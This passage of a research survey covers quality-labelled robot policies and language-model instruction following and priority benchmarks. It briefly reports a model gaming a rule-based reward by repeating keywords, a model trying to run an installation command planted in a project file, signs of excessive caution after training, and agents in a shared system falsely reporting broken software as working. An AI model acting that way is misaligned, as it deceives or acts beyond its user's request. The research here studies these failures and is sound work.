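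These experiments compare training methods and don't test the same trained robot with different labels. Running the final model with "Advantage: negative", or with no label, would have shown how much its performance depended on the label.

The method also depends on which mistakes the robot happens to make. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that severe failures are fairly rare in a robot's ordinary attempts. Its method deliberately creates bad situations, such as a slipped object, and records how to recover from them. The paper compares this method with an open-source reproduction of RECAP but concludes that the results do not show that either is better overall.

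### Whether the label affects the movements

A quality label can fail because it is wrong or because the policy makes little use of it. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines both problems on two tasks, stacking three bowls and hanging a key on a hook. For each task, the training data contained 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately made mistakes and then recovered.

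They trained a classifier to produce the labels by looking at two video frames and predicting whether the second is clearly further along in the task. They trained it on ordinary demonstrations, where a later frame usually shows more progress. They compared it with a reconstruction of pi*-0.6's labeling method. In the bowl task, the classifier recognized 79% of the useful frames and the reconstruction 71%, with almost equal precision. But the reconstruction's settings required it to label 30% of frames as bad, while the classifier labeled about 4% to 6% of the training frames that way. A more lenient threshold for the reconstruction might have removed much of the difference.

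They then varied how the label enters the network. In pi*-0.6, it is a few words of text, which have to pass through the vision-language model before they can influence the movement. In ALIGN, the label instead adjusts every layer of the part that generates actions:

h′ = h + g ⊙ F((1 + γ) ⊙ RMSNorm(h) + b).

Here h is the layer's input, F is its usual computation, and RMSNorm rescales h to a standard size. The label and the current stage of flow matching determine g, γ and b, so the label multiplies the signal, as the command does in the gated layers of upside-down reinforcement learning.

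To measure the label's influence, Wang and colleagues held the images, the noise and the stage of flow matching fixed and switched only the label. Let d be the resulting change in the network's output, and m its average over many situations. For two labels, their measure reduces to

2‖m‖² / (2‖m‖² + variance of d).

The measure is 1 if the label has the same effect everywhere and 0 if the effects cancel out. Its correlation with the robot's success rate was at least 0.93 on both tasks, though this is based on only six ways of supplying the label. It is a limited test of responsiveness because a tiny but consistent change scores 1, while a label that correctly moves the hand left in some situations and right in others can score 0.

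The table gives success rates over 30 attempts.

| Label and how the network receives it | Stack bowls | Hang key |
|---|---|---|
| No label, all demonstrations | 50% | 3% |
| Reconstructed pi*-0.6 label, as text | 50% | 27% |
| Classifier's label, as text | 70% | 40% |
| Classifier's label, in every action layer | 90% | 57% |

With so few attempts, the individual improvements are uncertain. On the bowls, the 95% confidence intervals are 52–83% for the 70% success rate and 74–97% for the 90% rate. Wang and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown that better labels and a better input route each improve success independently.

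A further test, opening a wardrobe door, suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require a label input. Over 50 attempts, plain imitation succeeded 34% of the time. Removing the 5.7% of frames that the classifier marked as bad raised this to 76%, and keeping them with a label raised it to 86%. Labeling the frames led to only five more successes than removing them, although the robot with the label was also faster when it succeeded, taking 43 seconds instead of 51.

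Finer labels did not help either. With text labels, the success rate for hanging the key fell from 40% with two quality levels to 20% with three and 17% with four. All of these levels came from the same rough measure of progress, so better ratings might still make finer requests useful.

The strongest evidence that where an input enters the network matters comes from a policy trained on three tasks at once. The policy received the usual instruction, and one version also received the task's category through the action layers. Adding the category raised success from 0% to 73% for unscrewing a bottle cap, from 27% to 80% for stacking bowls, and from 0% to 50% for hanging the key. The instruction already contained the category information, so a robot can fail to use its instruction because of how the network receives it, as well as because the scene makes it redundant.

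### Speed, mistakes and pictures of the next step

Physical Intelligence's next model, pi-0.7, released in April 2026, restores some of the choice that a two-valued label removes. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give the policy several descriptions of each recording:

| Input | Example | Where it comes from in training |
|---|---|---|
| Task and current step | "Peel vegetables", "pick up the peeler" | Written descriptions |
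| Speed | 8,000 steps | Length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | Human rating |
| Mistake | False | Human judgment of each segment |
| Subgoal images | The scene a few seconds later | Later frames or generated images |

With these labels, the model can learn from failures, slow demonstrations and the attempts of pi*-0.6 robots. Training randomly leaves out parts of the description so that users can leave them out too. In the experiments, the robot was always asked for a quality of 5 and no mistakes. Only 15% of the task's recordings were faster than the requested speed, so the request stayed within the range of the data.

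The speed input is close to a target return. Under pi*-0.6's reward, the return of a successful episode is minus its length, so asking for 8,000 steps is like asking for a return of about −8,000. A user could in principle ask for slow or fast work, but Ai and colleagues report results only for fast, high-quality settings. They therefore have no plot of requested against obtained speed like the return plots for decision transformers.

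On the laundry, espresso and box tasks, one pi-0.7 model roughly matched the separate pi*-0.6 specialists and had higher throughput on the harder laundry task and the box task. Versions of pi-0.7 trained without the speed, quality and mistake labels, or without the data from robots' own attempts, did worse on every task, especially in throughput.

In a more controlled experiment with T-shirts and shorts, Ai and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by speed and quality and trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as worse data was added, while those without could get worse. The labels must have affected the movements of the models trained with them, because a policy that ignored the labels would have been harmed by the added data too.

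Subgoal images make the request more specific. A separate image generator uses the robot's current view and the instruction for the next step to produce a picture of how the scene should look when the step is done. The robot gets new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes. Such a picture is much harder to ignore than a sentence, because the current view and the view a few seconds later largely determine the movement between them. Training was so much faster with these images that Ai and colleagues included them in only a quarter of the examples. The generator, which has learned from a vast number of images on the web, also does much of the work of interpreting the instruction.

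### Instructions that go against the recordings

Ai and colleagues tested counterfactual instructions in two tasks. In the first, the recordings showed the robot clearing tables by putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a dish bin, but the test required it to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash bin and five pieces of trash in the dish bin. In the second, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings of this task only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave.

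Pi-0.7 did much better than pi-0.5 and pi-0.6 on both the fridge and table-clearing tasks. The subgoal images were critical on the fridge task, which suggests that the policy did not follow the words reliably without them. But a robot could earn four of the six points on that task by opening and closing the two doors, without moving the food. On the table-clearing task, each point requires putting an object in the requested bin, so a robot that repeated its usual behavior would score zero.

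Comparing pi-0.7 with earlier models does not show what caused the improvement, because pi-0.7 also had more varied data and a memory of recent images. Testing the version trained without speed, quality and mistake labels on the reversed tasks would show whether those labels help a robot follow instructions or only help it work faster.

The model also followed instructions better than its predecessors in four kitchens and two bedrooms not seen in training. Each of the 14 tests in these rooms consisted of three to six instructions in sequence. In tests with objects on a table, all three models handled ordinary requests such as "pick up the spoon", but pi-0.7 was clearly better at unusual ones, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. Subgoal images further improved its performance on the unusual requests.

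### New tasks and new robot bodies

Some tests required pi-0.7 to combine skills in new ways. It could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, spin a desk fan and wipe a pair of headphones, although no recordings had been collected for these tasks. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes such results as the first signs of compositional generalization. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data substantially reduced success on short tasks of this kind. Removing a random 20% did much less harm, so the larger drop came from losing variety rather than from having less data.

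Longer tasks were too hard for the robot to do from a one-sentence request. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it needed a person to guide it through steps such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used these spoken instructions to train a second model to choose which familiar instruction the robot should follow next. With this model in place of the person, the robot did about as well, and the training required no new recordings of movements.

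Success rates were between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, and often exceeded 90% on familiar tasks. Ai and colleagues caution that they cannot be sure which tasks or pairings were new, because the dataset is so large that it may contain similar movements under other names. Videos of people and outside datasets did include similar appliances.

It is easier to check whether a robot body is new to the model, because the company knows which robots it used for which recordings. It had collected its laundry data mostly on small, light arms, and none of it on a pair of large industrial UR5e arms. With subgoal images, pi-0.7 folded a T-shirt on the large arms in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators who knew the small robot well, but had never folded a shirt with the large one, succeeded in 80.6%. On average, the operators completed 90.9% of the task and the model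 completed 85.6%. On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the large one, the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the longer arms better.

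## Language models given new or conflicting instructions

A chatbot's language model is also a conditioned policy. Its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it selects each one based on all the text so far. A robot receives its instruction and its camera images as different kinds of input, but a language model receives the task, the material to work on and any rules as one stream of text. It therefore has to distinguish instructions from other text and determine which instructions to follow when they conflict.

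### Rules that a program can check

Many requests include a rule about the form of the answer, such as "use at least 300 words" or "write only in lowercase". A short program can check whether a response obeys such a rule, without a human judge. The most popular test of this kind, IFEval, uses 25 types of rule. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

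Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned these 25 types of rule rather than the general skill. They built IFBench, which adds rules of 58 new types to 300 unpublished requests from real users. One rule requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. A strict score checks the response exactly as written. A loose score also accepts a response that passes after the checker removes its first or last line or some of its formatting.

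GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar rules. But they chose rules for IFBench that they expected to be hard, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

Their training experiments separate the two better because they change the training data and keep the test the same. One experiment tested models on familiar rules with new numbers. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower than models trained on the tested range. Models trained on a wider range that included the tested one did as well as those trained on the tested range alone, and often better.

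Another experiment left one category of rules out of training at a time. IFEval scores fell most without the rules about length or keywords, and hardly at all without the rules about letter case or format. This may be weak evidence about transfer between categories, because before this training the model already obeyed 94% of the format rules and 83% of the case rules, but only 69% of the length rules.

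### What training on more rules changes

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote another 29 types of rule for training and combined them with IFEval's 25. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each rule its response followed. Training on prompts with up to five or six rules worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three rules and IFBench's at most two.

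The rewards also had a side effect. In one example, a model had to solve a problem about a flower shop's profits, use several unrelated keywords and write at least 972 words. It ignored the flower shop and wrote the keywords over and over. To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second network that scores how well a response answers the request. If V is the reward for obeying the rules and S is this second score, the total reward is

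V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,

V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,

V otherwise.

The table shows the results for one version of Tülu 3. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of responses.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on rules | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for rules only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for rules and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

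Training on more rules clearly helped models follow unseen ones. The combined reward nearly restored general quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. That model trained for 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 in a typical run, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

Scores on IFBench have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public ranking, lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Current models can therefore follow most of these rules. It is less certain that they can follow unseen rules equally well, because IFBench's rules and checking programs have been public since 2025 and developers may have trained on them. IFBench also applies each rule to the whole response, whereas *LIFT* (2026) introduces a test with rules for only part of a response, along with rules about content.

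### Asking for a level of quality

Helpfulness and humor are harder for a program to measure than the number of sentences in a reply. Developers can train a model to respond to requests for such qualities by labeling its training text with scores. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this from the start of training. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate a text, scored the training text, and the language model learned to predict each token given the score. Asking it for highly rated text reduced undesirable content, such as offensive comments and personal information, by up to a factor of ten.

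This is close to the method behind pi*-0.6, the robot policy that always receives the label "Advantage: positive". As with the robots, removing bad data is a strong alternative. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that conditioning on scores was the best of five methods overall, but that filtering did better on a programming test.

SteerLM, another method from 2023, lets a user request levels of several attributes at once, such as helpfulness and humor. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version with levels from 0 to 4. One model learns from human ratings to predict nine attributes of a response and then labels a larger set of conversations. The language model then learns to produce each response given the prompt and the labels.

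According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original SteerLM training does not explicitly make responses match the requested attribute levels. The paper's revised method, SteerLM 2.0, uses Bayes' rule to reweight a model's ordinary replies, just as pi\*-0.6's advantage label reweights a robot's actions. A reply gets more weight if an attribute-prediction model assigns a higher probability to it having the requested levels. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and trains toward the resulting proportions. The result therefore depends on the attribute model. If that model scores exclamation marks as humor, the language model can match its target by adding exclamation marks.

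Nine attributes with five levels each allow 5⁹, or almost two million, combinations. Any ordinary set of conversations will lack many of them, especially those that people seldom produce, such as very helpful but incoherent replies. A model could get high ratings with every attribute set to its best level even if it ignored the levels, just as a decision transformer can score highly without following its target return. A proper test would request every level of each attribute, include combinations left out of training, and have the replies rated by people or by a model that had no part in the training.

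*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) conditions a model on written comments about its responses instead of numerical levels. The paper's version of SteerLM moved much further from the starting model and produced text with a very high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the text a low probability. That version differed from the original method in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of label is better.

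*Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a form of hindsight relabeling in which the model is trained with a signal extracted from the reply it has to produce. When a user later asks for a concept, that reply doesn't exist yet, so the system has to compute the signal from a description or examples. The paper notes that this change in the form of the request puts its model at a disadvantage against a baseline whose written instructions have the same form in training and use.

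### Which instruction should have priority

A company that builds a chatbot usually gives it standing instructions, and users add their own. Chat models receive these in separate messages, each marked with a role. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, proposed that models should follow the more privileged message when two conflict. OpenAI created artificial conflicts with three levels of priority and trained GPT-3.5 on them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as the first attempt to solve the problem by training.

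OpenAI later added a fourth level. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) give the order as

system > developer > user > tool.

The system message comes from the company that provides the model, and the developer message comes from whoever builds an application with it. A tool message contains what a program such as a search engine returned. Many models have no separate developer role, so developers write the system message.

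Guo and colleagues define the rule with sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that role i would accept, starting with the role of highest priority. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A user's request thus counts only if it is compatible with everything above it. The formula discards too much if it treats a whole message as one set. Suppose the system message requires at least 10 sentences, and the user asks for a blog post about Japan in fewer than 5. No response satisfies both messages, so the formula would discard the request for a blog post along with the length limit. A model should instead apply the rule to each instruction separately and write a blog post of at least 10 sentences.

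### Scoring two rules that conflict

The blog post comes from *Control Illusion*, in which Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on such conflicts. A program counts the sentences and puts each response in one of three groups:

| Length of the blog post | Rule obeyed | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 sentences | System | R1 |
| 4 sentences | User | R2 |
| 7 sentences | Neither | R3 |

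R1, R2 and R3 are the shares of responses that obey the system's rule, the user's rule and neither rule, so they add up to 1. If 30 of 100 responses obey the system's rule, 50 obey the user's and 20 obey neither, R1 is 30%. Geng and colleagues also calculate R1 / (R1 + R2), which leaves out the responses that obey neither rule. In this example it is 30/80, or 37.5%. This second measure shows how often the model followed the system's rule when it followed either one, but it can be high even for a model that usually follows neither.

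Geng and colleagues test each pair of conflicting rules in both arrangements. In one, the system message asks for at least 10 sentences and the user for fewer than 5, and in the other the rules are swapped. A model that ignores the system message and always writes 12 sentences would get a perfect score on the first arrangement but zero on the second, for an average of 50%. The full test combines 100 tasks, six pairs of conflicting rules and both arrangements, for a total of 1,200 cases.

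### Inability or the wrong priority

A model may break the system's rule because it can't follow that rule or because it gives priority to the user. To tell these apart, Geng and colleagues also tested the models on each rule alone. The table shows how often each model obeyed a single rule and how often it obeyed the system's rule in a conflict. The last column shows results when the prompt numbers the two rules and states which has priority.

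| Model | One rule alone | Conflict | Conflict with numbered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 71.4% |

Every model could follow most of the rules, so inability explains only a small part of the failures. The larger models could also prioritize the right rule when the prompt stated which one it was, so they had apparently not inferred this from the message's role.

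Some failures came from fixed preferences. All six models favored lowercase over capitals and at least 10 sentences over fewer than 5. But these preferences cannot explain the lowest scores, because a model with fixed preferences would average about 50% once the rules were swapped. Llama and Qwen scored far below that, so they must have favored the user's rule or often followed neither.

In the tests of one rule alone, the rule was always in the user's message. They therefore don't show whether a model takes in a system message when nothing contradicts it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, fill this gap with three versions of each task:

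- **Reference:** all instructions are in one user message.
- **Aligned:** the instructions are in separate messages and agree.
- **Conflict:** a message with lower priority contradicts one with higher priority.

IHEval has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, including translation and tool use. The following scores are for single requests with formatting rules, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from IFEval.

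| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 85.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 82.3 | 33.9 |
| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 82.9 | 14.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 68.4 | 10.8 |

Most models lost little when the rule moved to the system message, but lost most of their score when the user contradicted it, though Claude 3 Sonnet lost 12.5 points from the move alone. In 87% of the failures on tasks with formatting rules, the model followed only the lower-priority instruction. On other tasks, models sometimes combined the two instructions. For example, when the system message contained an instruction to list verbs and the user asked for a Spanish translation, Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish.

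The wording of the conflicting instruction also mattered, although it should not affect priority. In the word-extraction task, a stricter version reduced the average score from 31.8 to 9.3. A general reminder to put system messages first made no noticeable difference, whereas numbered rules produced a large improvement. Unlike those rules, the reminder leaves the model to work out which sentences conflict and which role each belongs to.

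### Position, role and label

In the tests of conflicting formatting rules, the system's rule always came first and the user's rule was next to the task, so models might have followed the user's rule because of its role or its position. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these influences by keeping each instruction's wording the same and changing only how the model received it. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI gpt-oss families. The instructions came from up to five sources, including an operator's policy, the user, a tool and a saved note. In one set of conflicts, the instructions asked for the same data field in different styles, such as camelCase and snake_case.

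The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when each had its own message. Results from single-message tests may therefore not apply to conversations, where conflicting instructions can arrive in separate messages.

The system role gave an early instruction little protection in the Qwen models:

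| Models | Followed the operator's early instruction over a later one |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 63% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 76% |

On Qwen 3, an early instruction from the user, a tool or a note did better than one from the operator, at 11% to 31%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system and developer messages, which probably explains some of the difference between the model families, though they also differ in other ways.

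These percentages leave out replies that followed none of the instructions. With those included, the figure for the smaller gpt-oss model falls from 63% to 35%, because it often took no action. A keyword search found hedging or a mention of the conflict in at most 3% of each model's replies that followed an instruction, so a user would seldom learn that the model had dropped another.

### Priorities the model has to read

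Four roles are too few for some systems. A group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, who all write in the user role. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a priority number next to each instruction and tells the model to follow the lower number when instructions conflict. Its benchmark has 427 programming tasks and 426 other tasks based on real agents, with up to 12 levels of priority. The numbers are assigned at random, so a model can't rely on an instruction's position or on what usually takes priority.

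Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 39.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%. These models are from early 2026. The scoring is strict, because a response fails if it breaks any rule that should apply. Programming tasks have six such rules, and the other tasks have about 13 each. A model with an independent 90% chance of following each rule would pass only 53% of tasks with six rules and 25% of tasks with 13.

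A more controlled comparison kept the number of applicable rules constant and added conflicting ones. Accuracy was 7 to 24 percentage points lower, depending on the model, on tasks with up to 11 conflicts than on tasks with none, so the conflicts themselves were part of the difficulty. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. Laddha and colleagues found a similar benefit with numbered priorities. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, reasoning raised the largest Qwen 3.5 model's compliance from 76% to 95%.

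Models responded to more than the order of the numbers. When the numbers changed slightly but their order stayed the same, GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16.4% of the programming tasks, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Training on one kind of conflict and testing on others

Geng and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama model on four types of conflict and tested it on two others. The improvements were inconsistent. Later work with more varied training did better. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple rules that a program can check, such as "the output must be valid JSON", with conflicting messages that became harder as the model improved. They then tested it on conflicts from other sources:

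| Conflict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The gain did not extend to conflicts between the two higher levels. The model also did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two models on conflicts that hardly ever occur in practice. For example, the system message might tell the model to put the user's message between XML tags, while the user tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. Following either instruction means processing the other as text. The correct response, which a program can generate exactly, is the user's message between the tags. The researchers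 created 9,544 such conflicts and trained the models to prefer the correct response to the one that obeys the user.

They measured the effect with a ratio:

conflict resistance = performance with a conflict / performance without one.

Resistance is a model's success rate with a conflict divided by its success rate without one, so a model that succeeds 60% of the time with a conflict and 80% without one has a resistance of 75%. Dividing by the success rate without a conflict serves the same purpose as testing each rule alone. On four existing benchmarks, which included conflicts between formatting rules, between tasks, and between users and tools, average resistance rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. It rose in all ten categories measured.

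A model can succeed in this training by treating every lower-priority message as mere text. If it did this everywhere, it would be useless, because it would process a user's question instead of answering it. The models had not gone that far, since their average performance on eight benchmarks without conflicts changed by less than two points. But resistance exceeded 100% in a few cases, meaning that a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive caution and suggest adding examples without conflicts to the training.

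### From written answers to actions

Some of these findings carry over to agents that use tools or control a computer. Training on the artificial conflicts, which contained only text, also improved performance on tasks with tools. In one example, a file in a software project contained an instruction to run an installation command, though the user had only asked for an analysis. Qwen3.5-9B tried to run the command before the training, but afterward it summarized the project and asked first.

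The effect of a message's role generalizes less well across types of instruction. Laddha and colleagues compared an operator's policy in the system message with the same words, labeled as the operator's, in a user message, placing both at the start of the conversation. For gpt-oss, which receives the policy as a developer message, the privileged role raised compliance with formatting rules by 11 to 14 percentage points. But when the policy specified which tool to call or where to write a file, the privileged role lowered compliance in every model they tested, by 6 to 49 points.

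The cause is unclear. These models receive their tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so a policy in that message is next to them, while a policy in a user message comes later. The policy's position relative to the tool descriptions may matter more than the role of the message that contains it.

Agents also have to get many steps right in a row. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents that share a computer system with other agents. Another agent may report that broken software is working, or may have locked a file that the tested agent needs. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.8% of the individual checks but scored 18.6% on the hard tasks, where Claude Opus 5 scored 13.6%. These conflicts involve facts and shared resources as well as instructions, so low scores do not necessarily mean that the agents prioritized the wrong instruction. GPT-6 Astra often stopped before releasing its locks or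 handing over the remaining work, which a test of written answers would not detect.
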